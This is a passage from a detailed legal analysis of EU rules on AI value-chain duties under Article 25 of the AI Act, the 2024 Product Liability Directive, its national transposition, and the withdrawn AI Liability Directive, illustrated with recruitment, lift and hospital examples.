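The duty to disclose failure modes matters most after an accident. If the Canadian firm knew that its software handled short job histories badly and did not tell the reseller, it has breached a specific duty under the new wording. Under the old wording, it could have argued that the information was not "necessary". Article 25 still protects trade secrets, however, and the companies may disagree about how much the firm can disclose about a weakness without revealing protected details of the model.

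A provider is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot developer that prohibits use in recruitment therefore owes no documentation to an employer that uses the chatbot for recruitment anyway. The employer becomes the provider and takes on all the duties, but has no right under this paragraph to the information it needs to fulfil them. This may be fair to the developer, but it does little to protect job applicants. The wording suits only the change-of-purpose trigger, because a provider whose system is already high-risk cannot sensibly forbid customers to make it high-risk.

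Schnurr notes that the Act does not specify where the developer must state such a ban or whether technical safeguards must support it. The Act also does not seem to require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A company that sells access to its system through an online interface may have thousands of customers and know little about what they do with it. It could therefore lose the role of provider for one customer's version, and acquire a duty to help, without knowing it.

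### Agreements with suppliers

A provider of a high-risk system usually depends on other companies for parts of it. Article 25(4) requires the provider and each third-party supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Since July 2026, this requirement has expressly covered suppliers of AI models. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and make breaches punishable, but Article 25 itself sets no penalty.

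The agreement requirement does not apply to tools, services, processes and components that a supplier offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. If the Canadian firm uses a free program to extract text from CVs, it needs no agreement with the volunteers who maintain it, but if it downloads a free language model to rank the applicants, it needs one with the model's developer, who may not know that the firm is using the model.

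The same problem arises when suppliers have suppliers of their own. The companion CERRE paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), gives the example of a high-risk system built on one company's general-purpose system, which runs on another company's model. Read literally, Article 25(4) calls for separate agreements with both companies. Schnurr proposes that information should instead pass along the chain of existing contracts, with each company obtaining what it needs from its own suppliers. The duty would bind only suppliers with a direct contract that concerns the high-risk system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use, unless they knew of it and had accepted it.

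The proposal is practical, since nobody can sign an agreement with a company they cannot identify. But Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out, and the proposal would largely undo the legislature's decision on open models. Someone who downloads a free model rarely has a contract with its developer about a particular recruitment tool, so under the proposal the developer would usually owe that person nothing. Large suppliers would benefit from the proposal. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the CERRE series, though they are not responsible for its conclusions.

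These agreements could determine whether anyone can find out why a system failed. Schnurr notes that the Act's rules on serious incidents require the provider to cooperate with the authorities but place no matching duty on its suppliers. Any duty on the model company to help with the investigation must therefore come from Article 25(4) and the agreement. When a system calls a model over the internet, the provider typically has no access to the model company's logs. A lift maker or recruitment firm would benefit from a contract that gives it access to those logs, along with notice of updates and of similar incidents at other customers. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for such agreements.

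### Fine-tuning, continued learning and agents

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of the modified model as well as of the system it builds. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold for becoming the model's provider at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes this threshold as an "indicative criterion". A company that crosses it has a model provider's duties only for its modification.

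Few employers will come near this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a language model on 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments such models process), and a recruitment firm fine-tunes it on 50,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens in total. If each token takes about the same amount of computing, the firm has used 1/300,000 of the computing used to train the original model.

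Training on those 50,000 applications could still greatly change who gets an interview, especially if they reflect years of biased hiring. The rules for systems deal with this better because they depend on purpose and effect rather than on computing power. The recruitment firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system when it sells the tool under its own name, however little training it did. If a customer later fine-tunes the tool on its own hiring records, which the firm had not planned for, and this changes the tool's accuracy for older applicants, the customer has probably made a substantial modification.

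Some systems continue to learn during use. Under Article 43(4), the resulting changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. A ranking tool can therefore adjust to recruiters' choices without being substantially modified, if its performance stays within the limits the provider assessed. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell providers to anticipate such changes in their risk management.

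If the tool drifts beyond those limits, it may need a new assessment, but it is hard to say who modified it. The recruiters supplied the feedback, and the provider designed the software to learn from it. Article 25 makes a third party the provider only if it "makes" the modification, and ordinary use of a learning system hardly fits that description. The better view is that the original provider keeps its role. Schnurr also raises the possibility of checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. Without these checks, a provider could change its system completely over two years without triggering a reassessment.

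Connected systems can fail even when every provider keeps to its plan. In Schnurr's hospital example, one AI system estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The provider of the risk system releases an update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update follows a plan the provider declared in advance, so it is not a substantial modification. But the ward system was calibrated to the old scores, and it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has modified the ward system, and the Act does not make clear who is responsible for the combination. The hospital is the most obvious candidate because it connected the two systems, but it may not have known that the meaning of the scores had changed.

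AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with tools such as email and web search, make it harder to tell when a manufacturer or deployer becomes the provider. In an FAQ, the European Commission gives its preliminary view that agents are not a separate category and that the Act's definitions of systems and models are sufficient to cover them. The definitions may well cover agents, but the rules on when roles change fit them poorly.

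Suppose an office manager tells a general-purpose agent to fill a vacancy by Friday. The agent reads 50 CVs, discards 40 and books interviews with the other ten. Under the draft classification guidelines, the agent's developer may already be a high-risk provider if it advertised the agent for all kinds of office work. If the developer had consistently excluded recruitment, an authority could argue that the manager's instruction changed the agent's purpose and made the employer the provider. That argument is fairly strong because the manager asked the agent to fill a job, but it would be much weaker if the manager had told it to clear an inbox that happened to contain applications. Schnurr concludes that the change-of-purpose rule does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

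Supplier agreements are also a poor fit for AI agents, because an agent may pick a search engine or database while it is working, and the company behind that service may never learn that it contributed to a hiring decision. Schnurr observes that the open-source exception does not obviously cover such services, which are often free to use but rarely open source.

### Names and trade marks in product liability

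Product liability law has its own rule about names, which covers more companies than Article 25 does. Under Article 3 of the 1985 Directive, a "producer" includes the company that made the product and anyone who presents themselves as its producer by putting their name, trade mark or other distinguishing feature on it.

The Court of Justice applied this rule to a brand owner in *Fennia v Philips* (C-264/21), decided in July 2022. After a coffee machine caused a fire in Finland, the insurer Fennia compensated the owner and sought to recover the money from Koninklijke Philips, the Dutch parent company of the Philips group. A subsidiary had made the machine in Romania. The machine carried the Philips and Saeco trade marks, and its label also gave the subsidiary's name. The Court held that a company that puts its mark on a product, or allows another company to do so, counts as a producer even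 if it does not present itself as the maker in any other way.

In *Ford Italia* (C-157/23), decided in December 2024, the supplier had not put the mark on the car itself. An Italian driver sued over an airbag that failed to open in a 2001 accident. A German Ford company had built the car, and Ford Italia had supplied it to the dealer. Ford Italia argued that it was only a supplier and had identified the manufacturer. The Court held that a supplier counts as a producer if the mark on the product matches the manufacturer's name and also matches the supplier's name or a distinctive part of the supplier's name. Such a supplier uses the shared name to present itself as responsible for the product's quality, and buyers trust it much as they would the manufacturer.

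Suppose a German company makes the lift with the AI doors and marks it with the group's name. Its Italian sales subsidiary, which shares that name, supplies the lift to a building in Bologna. Under the AI Act, the German company is the provider and the subsidiary is a distributor, with much lighter duties. But if the doors break a passenger's wrist, she can treat the subsidiary as a producer and claim full compensation from it under strict liability. The subsidiary may then seek to recover that compensation from the German company.

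The Court is unlikely to extend *Ford Italia* to Article 25 of the AI Act. Both the Act and the 1985 Directive refer to putting a name on something, and the Court did not take those words literally in that case. But under the Directive, several producers can be liable for the same damage, so adding the subsidiary gives the passenger another company to claim from. Under Article 25(2), a new provider replaces the old one. If the shared name made the subsidiary a provider, the German company could pass its duties to a sales office that has no engineers.

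Under the AI Act, a reseller that puts its own brand on a high-risk system can agree with the developer that the developer will keep the provider's duties. But under Article 12 of the 1985 Directive, a producer cannot limit or exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. A company that sold a medical device under its own brand and left all the AI Act work to the developer could therefore still have to compensate a patient injured by the device. The 2024 Directive defines a manufacturer similarly, so a company's brand is likely to remain a ground for liability.

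## The 2024 Product Liability Directive

The EU wrote the 1985 Directive for physical goods, and lawyers long disagreed about whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) ends that dispute by defining software as a product, so strict liability now extends to AI systems.

The new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text covered only those released after 9 December, and the 1985 Directive covers only those released before that date, so neither law would have covered a product released on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. The old rules will still apply to someone hurt in 2030 by a lift that entered service in 2025.

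### What the claimant must prove

The passenger whose wrist was broken by the lift doors has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, as under the 1985 Directive. The damage must be of a type the new Directive covers, and the defendant must be on its list of liable parties.

Parties will now rarely dispute whether AI software is a product. According to the directive's recitals, software is a product whether it runs on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied by subscription, and the provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business. If a lift maker builds such software into its doors, the lift maker is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. Information as such, such as the text of an e-book, is not a product, which will matter for false statements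 by chatbots.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. One passenger's own beliefs about lift doors are therefore irrelevant. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside it. If a product is meant to prevent harm, like a sensor that stops doors from closing on people, courts must also consider any failure to do so. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, so a provider could not easily blame a tired overseer for approving a dangerous output.

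It is harder to say what safety the public may expect from AI. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), a paper from the European Law Institute, a non-profit that works on European law reform, interprets Article 7 to mean that a claimant can rely on how the software behaved, without examining the code or showing how it could have been written better. But the paper also cautions that errors are normal and largely unavoidable in software, and that the law does not promise absolute safety. Suppose a diagnostic system misses 3% of tumours and specialists miss 5%. A patient whose tumour the system missed may struggle to show a defect, unless any specialist would have seen the tumour. It is still disputed whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits in this way. The Court of Justice can settle that question, but national courts will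 decide whether a particular system was safe enough.

### Which losses count

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. Article 6 covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes the defective product itself, property used exclusively for work, and data used even partly for work. If faulty charging software sets fire to a laptop that a photographer uses both at work and at home, she can claim for the laptop and her holiday pictures but not for her clients' pictures. The Austrian blogger Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the old €500 deduction for property damage disappears.

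Financial loss counts only when it follows from one of these harms. If the broken wrist keeps the passenger off work for six weeks, she can claim her lost wages, but the 58-year-old applicant whom the recruitment software ranked near the bottom cannot claim the wages of the job she never got. Under the recitals, purely economic loss, privacy breaches and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The Directive therefore leaves out much of the harm that Annex III systems cause, such as unfair refusals of jobs, loans or university places, and will mainly help people whom AI injures physically or psychologically.

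The result can be odd when the product is an AI agent. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. It also explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. Under the Directive, someone whose family photographs are deleted by an agent can claim the cost of recovering them, but she has no claim if the agent sends her savings to a fraudster.

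A victim whose loss the Directive does not cover may still have a claim under contract law or national tort law, which the Directive leaves in place. For the losses it does cover, companies cannot exclude or limit their liability to the victim by contract, and member states cannot cap it.

### Who can be liable

Article 8 lists the possible defendants. Some are liable only if the claimant has no better target in the EU.

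| Party | When it can be liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | It develops or makes the product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name on it. Making a product for one's own use also counts. |
| Component manufacturer | Its defective component, which may be software, made the whole product defective, and the product's manufacturer built it in or agreed to its integration. |
| Substantial modifier | It changes the product substantially, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service. |
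| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU. |
| Fulfilment service provider, such as a warehouse that packs and ships goods | The manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or authorised representative there. |
| Distributor | The claimant cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. |
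| Online marketplace | The same conditions apply as for a distributor, and the average consumer would think that the marketplace, or a trader under its control, supplies the product. |

A deployer that only uses an AI system is not on this list, so the passenger's claim against the building's owner would have to rest on national law, however badly the owner maintained the lift doors.

A deployer can, however, become a manufacturer. If a hospital commissions a software house to write a diagnostic system for it, both are manufacturers, the hospital because it had the product developed and the software house because it developed it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the software house may have no role.

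A hospital that buys a finished system and retrains it on its own scans is a harder case. The Directive takes its test for substantial modification from product safety law, which for high-risk AI presumably means the AI Act. Where safety law has no test, a change is substantial if the manufacturer did not foresee it in its risk assessment and it changes the hazard or raises the risk. The modifier must also supply the product or put it into service, and this hospital only continues to use it. But the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new, so the hospital's first use of the retrained system may well count as putting it into service.

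If so, the hospital is liable as a manufacturer, unless it proves that the defect lay in a part it did not change. The original developer would automatically lose the provider's role under Article 25 of the AI Act, but under the Directive it remains liable if the system was already defective when the developer sold it.

If several parties are liable for the same damage, Article 12 lets the victim claim the full amount from any one of them. Under Article 13, a third party's conduct does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. If the lift was defective and the building's owner had also ignored a warning to recalibrate it, the lift maker still owes the passenger full compensation. Only her own fault, or that of someone for whom she is responsible, can reduce the sum. National law mostly determines how the companies then share the cost, but the Directive lets a manufacturer agree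 in advance not to recover the money from a small software firm whose component it uses.

### Unexpected behaviour and updates

Article 7(2)(c) requires courts to consider how a product's ability to keep learning, or to acquire new features, affects its safety. Recital 32 explains that people may expect manufacturers to design software and algorithms to prevent hazardous behaviour. A manufacturer that gives a product the ability to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

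Recitals help to interpret the articles but cannot override them, and Article 10 requires the claimant to prove a defect. A maker is therefore not liable for every unexpected harm, although the recital read alone suggests that it is. The European Law Institute takes the more modest view that a hazardous ability to evolve can itself be the defect. Suppose a lift's door system learns from passengers' movements to close sooner, and after a year it starts closing on people who walk slowly. The lift maker could not then defend itself by showing that the doors were safe when they left the factory.

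The wording of Article 7(2)(c) fits a system that keeps learning after release better than it fits a fixed model. A language model that has not changed since its release can give a thousand safe answers and then a dangerous one to an unusual prompt. The provision would help a claimant less in such a case, so she would probably have to rely on the general test of expected safety. She may still win, since unusual prompts are foreseeable.

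The manufacturer's control over the product matters at least as much as learning. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer keeps control while it is able to supply updates, either itself or through another company. It also has control over third-party components and changes that it authorises. Merely making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, does not amount to consent. Normally a manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably arose after release. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the cause is something within the manufacturer's control:

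- software, including an update
- a connected digital service that the product needs for one of its functions
- the lack of an update necessary for safety
- a substantial modification.

The Directive does not require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous fault and did not may be liable for the resulting harm. If the manufacturer supplies the fix and the building's owner never installs it, the manufacturer is not liable for the missing update.

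These rules help in the hospital case, where an update to one AI system changed the risk scores that the ward's alarm system relied on. The AI Act does not make anyone clearly responsible for that combination. Under the Directive, an injured patient could argue that the alarm system was defective because its maker should have foreseen changes in the scores, or that the update was defective because it disrupted systems known to depend on those scores. She could sue both makers, but she would still have to establish a defect in at least one product.

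Liability normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury takes long to appear. A substantial modification, but not an ordinary update, starts a new ten-year period. According to recital 40, a product that changes substantially through an update or continuous learning is treated as reaching the market when the change occurs. An AI system first sold in 2024 could therefore come under the new Directive if it later changes substantially.

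### When the software is part of a service

The Directive covers software that customers use through a subscription, but it does not cover services as such. A chatbot on a company's server could be either. The European Law Institute proposes to decide by who mainly uses the software, much as one would distinguish a person who buys a car from a person who takes a taxi. It suggests considering:

- who chooses this software over other means of doing the task
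- who decides when and how often to run it
- who enters the prompts or other data
- who is primarily responsible for checking the output.

On these criteria, a companion chatbot is a product, because the person who talks to it makes all of these decisions. So is an app that tells people whether a mole looks cancerous. If a hospital runs similar software on a patient's tissue sample, the hospital is the user. The patient can bring a product claim against the developer but not against the hospital, which provides a service. The Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2011 in *Dutrueux* (C-495/10). The European Law Institute notes that the hospital in that case had no product liability for a defective heated mattress made by another company.

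A hospital can, however, be subject to product liability if it made the product itself. In *Veedfald* (C-203/99), decided in 2001, a Danish hospital used a defective perfusion fluid to flush an organ before a transplant. Another hospital run by the same authority had made the fluid, which was never on sale. The Court nevertheless held that the authority had put it into circulation, so product liability applied. The 2024 Directive adopts this result by covering products that manufacturers make for their own use.

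If courts extend *Veedfald* to software, a company could not avoid strict liability by offering only a service. A social media platform that wrote its own content-ranking algorithm could be liable as the algorithm's manufacturer, even if running the platform is a service. The paper doubts whether the Court would go that far, because the algorithm is so closely interwoven with the service that treating it separately might erase the distinction between products and services. A laboratory can test a perfusion fluid as a separate object, which is harder to do with a ranking algorithm. The analogy seems much stronger for a hospital's own diagnostic software.

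A third possibility is that the online service behind a phone app might count as a "related service", which the Directive treats as a component. The app itself is clearly a product. The Institute concedes that this may be far-fetched. All of these proposals are tentative until the Court rules, and they come from a group whose earlier work influenced the Directive.

Even when software counts as a product, it often causes harm only through a human decision. A doctor may rely on a wrong diagnosis, or a user may follow a chatbot's advice. The Directive does not define the causal link it requires, so national law largely decides whether the human's choice breaks that link.

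### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant rarely has access to training data, test results or error logs. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant has to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees them. It can also order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, the defendant may have to compile new documents from existing data, such as a list of every time the door sensor failed to detect someone. Defendants can also ask for evidence from the claimant.

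Article 9 applies only between the parties to the lawsuit. If the building's owner holds the lift's logs and is not a defendant, whether the passenger can get them depends on national law. The logs could also be deleted before she sues. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the liable company, but the AI Act obliges deployers to keep logs for only six months. A prudent claimant would ask the owner to preserve them straight away.

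Article 10 then makes proof easier through presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. The court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the damage in question.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

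The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. Lift doors that close on a person standing in plain view seem comparable. A diagnostic system that misreads one scan probably is not, because even a good system sometimes makes mistakes.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, Article 10(3) also requires the court to presume that the defect caused the damage. For example, once the court has established that a door sensor overlooks people in dark clothing, an injured passenger who wore a black coat does not have to prove what the sensor registered at the time.

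Article 10(4) contains the presumption most relevant to AI. It applies when, despite disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical complexity. She then only has to show that the defect or link is likely, whereas national law often requires a high degree of probability. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity. They also say she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why this makes proof difficult. If the diagnostic system missed her tumour and two similar ones that month, this might be enough to meet the lower standard.

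Neither "excessive" nor "likely" has a fixed meaning. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions. The concern is reasonable because a lenient court could treat almost every AI case as excessively difficult to prove. But without a rule like this, the companies with the least explainable systems would be the hardest to sue. Earlier judgments on pacemakers and vaccines may give courts some guidance.

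### The remaining defences

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. A component maker can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the larger product or in the instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. A sensor company could use this defence if the lift maker had ordered it to reduce the sensor's range.

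Compliance with the law is a defence only when the compliance itself caused the defect. A lift maker, for example, would have to prove that a legal requirement made the doors dangerous. Proving that it met every duty under the AI Act would not be enough.

The most controversial defence is the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), under which a company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company's own ignorance does not help it. The relevant period continues after release for as long as the manufacturer controls the product. If researchers publish a method for detecting a flaw two years after release, a provider that can still update its system will struggle to rely on the defence for later accidents.

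The defence concerns whether the defect could be discovered, and a particular output is only a symptom of the defect. AI providers may argue that nobody could have predicted the exact output, but everyone in the industry knows that language models sometimes invent facts. A medical chatbot's provider should therefore not escape liability merely because nobody had seen the chatbot make a particular false claim before. The provider would have a better argument if the type of failure was previously unknown.

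### Using the AI Act in a damages claim

The presumption based on breached safety requirements connects the Directive to the AI Act. Suppose a passenger shows in 2029 that a lift's door system lacked the robustness that Article 15 of the Act requires. Because that requirement is partly meant to prevent injuries, the court would presume a defect. The recitals also mention products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so a provider that omitted this function could not benefit from the missing evidence.

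The presumption of defectiveness in Article 10(2)(b) applies only when the product itself fails to meet a requirement, so not every breach of the AI Act triggers it. A provider that reports an incident late, or a deployer that fails to train the people who oversee the system, breaches the Act without making the product non-compliant. The requirement must also protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered, so a rule meant only to prevent discrimination would not help someone with a broken wrist. The claimant must also prove the breach, which is difficult when the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure.

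A more immediate obstacle is that the high-risk duties start only in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts. For lift models that the transitional rules exempt, claimants may never be able to invoke the presumption through the AI Act.

In the meantime, courts can apply other safety rules. Lifts and medical devices have their own laws, the General Product Safety Regulation covers many other consumer products, and a breach of any of these can raise the same presumption. Some parts of the AI Act also already apply, including its ban on certain manipulative systems that cause significant harm. If a chatbot manipulated someone into hurting herself, she might invoke this ban, though a court would first have to accept it as a product safety requirement.

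Claimants can also rely on the general test of expected safety, the presumptions for obvious malfunctions and for excessive difficulties in proving a case, and the rules on disclosure. A recall counts as evidence but does not by itself create a presumption. It is less clear whether a court may treat the postponed duties as a sign of what the public can already expect. The lift maker would reply that the legislature postponed them because the technical standards were not ready. This is fairly convincing for detailed documentation, but much less so for basic precautions such as testing the doors on people of different sizes.

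### National law in December 2026

The Directive does not apply by itself to disputes between private parties. Each member state has to write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany will meet that deadline. According to Januschewsky, the Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and the official gazette published it on 27 October. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), presents this as the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts will still have to work out which software errors justify compensation.

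Austria will almost certainly be late in transposing the directive. The Ministry of Justice sent a draft to parliament only on 23 October, and the consultation ended on 12 November. As of 4 December, Januschewsky had found no government bill on parliament's website.

Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Croatia and Lithuania had followed by mid-August 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington. By then, eight more countries, including Germany, had published bills. In June, Faegre Drinker found no significant public progress in 13 states, among them France, Spain, Poland and Belgium. Lithuania and Cyprus were also on that list, so some of the others may have made progress since.

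The Directive is meant to harmonise the law fully, but it expressly leaves some choices to member states. Under Article 18, a state can keep an existing rule that denies companies the development risk defence. It can introduce a new rule of this kind only for specific types of product and in the public interest. Finland's draft omits the defence, as its old law did. Inside Privacy lists nine states that keep the defence, some with exceptions: Croatia, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany, Hungary, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden. The German draft made an exception for genetically engineered products, and Hungary restricts the defence for medicines. A medical AI provider could therefore escape liability for an undiscoverable defect in Germany but not in Finland.

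Other differences are harder to reconcile with the Directive. According to Faegre Drinker, Swedish and Finnish drafts omit the word "excessive" from the test in Article 10(4), which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Denmark's draft keeps a separate rule that makes distributors liable unless they prove they were not at fault. If a defendant challenges such a rule, the Court of Justice may have to decide whether it is compatible with full harmonisation.

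A missed deadline leaves victims worse off. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company, so an Austrian injured by a new AI product after 8 December would have to sue under Austria's existing law. The court must interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as possible, which may help with a flexible term such as "defect", but a judge cannot simply add presumptions and disclosure duties that the statute lacks. A claim against a public body, such as a public hospital that wrote its own software, is more promising, because claimants can rely on sufficiently clear provisions of a directive against the state.

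The victim could also sue Austria for failing to transpose the Directive on time. The Court of Justice has recognised such claims since *Francovich* in 1991. She would have to show that the Directive was meant to give her rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious and that it caused her loss. The Directive clearly gives rights to injured people, and the Court treats a complete failure to transpose a directive on time as a serious breach. Causation would be difficult to prove, because she would have to show that she lost under the old rules but would have won under the new ones.

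The Commission can also act against member states that miss the deadline. In September 2026 it sent formal notices over several other directives and gave the governments two months to reply (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026). Such action puts pressure on governments but does not compensate anyone injured in the meantime.

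## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the dispute over a replacement

The 2024 Directive leaves out discrimination and most purely financial losses, and does not apply to deployers that only use an AI system. Victims in these cases rely mainly on national fault-based law. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as the AI Liability Directive, would have made such claims easier to prove. The Commission withdrew it in 2025, and a year later members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were arguing about whether to bring it back.

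### What the Commission proposed

The proposal's recitals, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)496* (2022), state that causation can be excessively difficult to prove in a fault-based claim about AI, because the victim must link something the defendant did to a particular output. The Commission proposed two rules on evidence and left the definitions of fault and damage to each country. Member states could also have kept any rules more favourable to claimants.

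The first rule, on disclosure, would have let a court order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to hand over evidence about it (Article 3, in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*). A victim could have asked for this before suing anyone, if the company had already refused her request and she had enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence, and could have obtained evidence from a company that was not a defendant. The 2024 Directive's disclosure rule does not offer this help to someone still trying to find out whom to sue.

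If a defendant had disobeyed the court's order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. Refusing the victim's own request for the evidence would not have had this effect.

The second rule, in Article 4, divided causation into two links, one from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output and one from the output to the damage. If the claimant met certain conditions, the court would presume the first link, but the claimant would still have to prove the second.

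Suppose the supermarket chain's software rejected the 58-year-old applicant automatically because of her low score, and the chain's ten-year form went against the instructions. The table shows what she would have had to establish against each company.

| | Canadian firm (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | She proves a breach of the AI Act's requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, or a failure to correct or recall a non-compliant system immediately | She proves that the chain did not use or monitor the software as instructed, did not suspend it when it should have, or fed it irrelevant data |
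| Link from fault to score | The court presumes it if the fault is reasonably likely to have influenced the score | Same |
| Link from score to damage | She proves that the score led to her rejection and her loss | Same |

Without the presumption, she would have to show that the missing years, rather than her postcode or another answer on the form, lowered her score. She would probably need an expert to rerun software she cannot access. With the presumption, the chain would have to show that its breach made no difference, for instance by entering her full job history and getting the same rejection.

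A provider could be at fault only for the listed breaches, while a deployer could also be at fault for breaching other duties under EU or national law. In either case, the duty had to be directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. Someone with a physical injury therefore could not have relied on a provider's failure to file documents with an authority.

The presumption had large gaps. According to the recitals, the directive did not need to cover damage caused by a human decision when the AI system only supplied information or advice. If a recruiter had rejected the applicant after looking at the ranking, the chain could have argued that the presumption did not apply. Many deployers could have made this argument, because the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

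A defendant could also avoid the presumption for a high-risk system by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The recitals mention the AI Act's logging and documentation as a possible source of that evidence. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

The applicant would have gained more against the Canadian firm than against the chain. EU law on employment discrimination already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once she shows facts that suggest discrimination, but it does not clearly shift that burden to a software company that was not hiring her.

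### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

The Commission put the proposal on a list of planned withdrawals on 11 February 2025, approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later told Parliament that national governments in the Council had been very reluctant to take it forward.

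Some observers suspected American pressure because the announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that such pressure may have influenced the Commission, but notes that the proposal already had poor prospects.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the member states, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022, however, the Commission had argued that national laws would diverge if the EU did nothing. Both arguments have some merit. The directive would have produced different results in different countries because it left 27 concepts of fault in place. Withdrawing it leaves those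 differences and also means there are no common rules on evidence.

Parliament's rapporteur, the German centre-right MEP Axel Voss, also supported the directive as a way to bring national liability laws together, though he was prepared to drop the text if it added no value, according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski strongly opposed keeping it. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that some in industry also welcomed the withdrawal as a chance to simplify fragmented AI rules, while critics called it a "strategic mistake".

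Voss and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei asked the Commission to bring back an updated version of the directive. Parliament could also have challenged the withdrawal in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted against doing so on 3 December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

### The case for strict liability

Other critics thought the proposal too weak. In September 2024, Parliament's research service recommended a broader scope and strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*.

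The Italian private law professor Andrea Bertolini (2025) made the most detailed criticism in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee. He argues that the presumption would rarely have helped claimants, because they would first have had to prove the hardest part of the case themselves. Suppose a car with an optional self-driving mode leaves the road on a bend and hits a parked vehicle. The steering may have failed, or the driver may have switched the self-driving mode off or ignored a warning to take over. To benefit from the presumption, the owner of the parked vehicle would have to prove that the AI system's output caused the crash, even though nobody knows what caused it.

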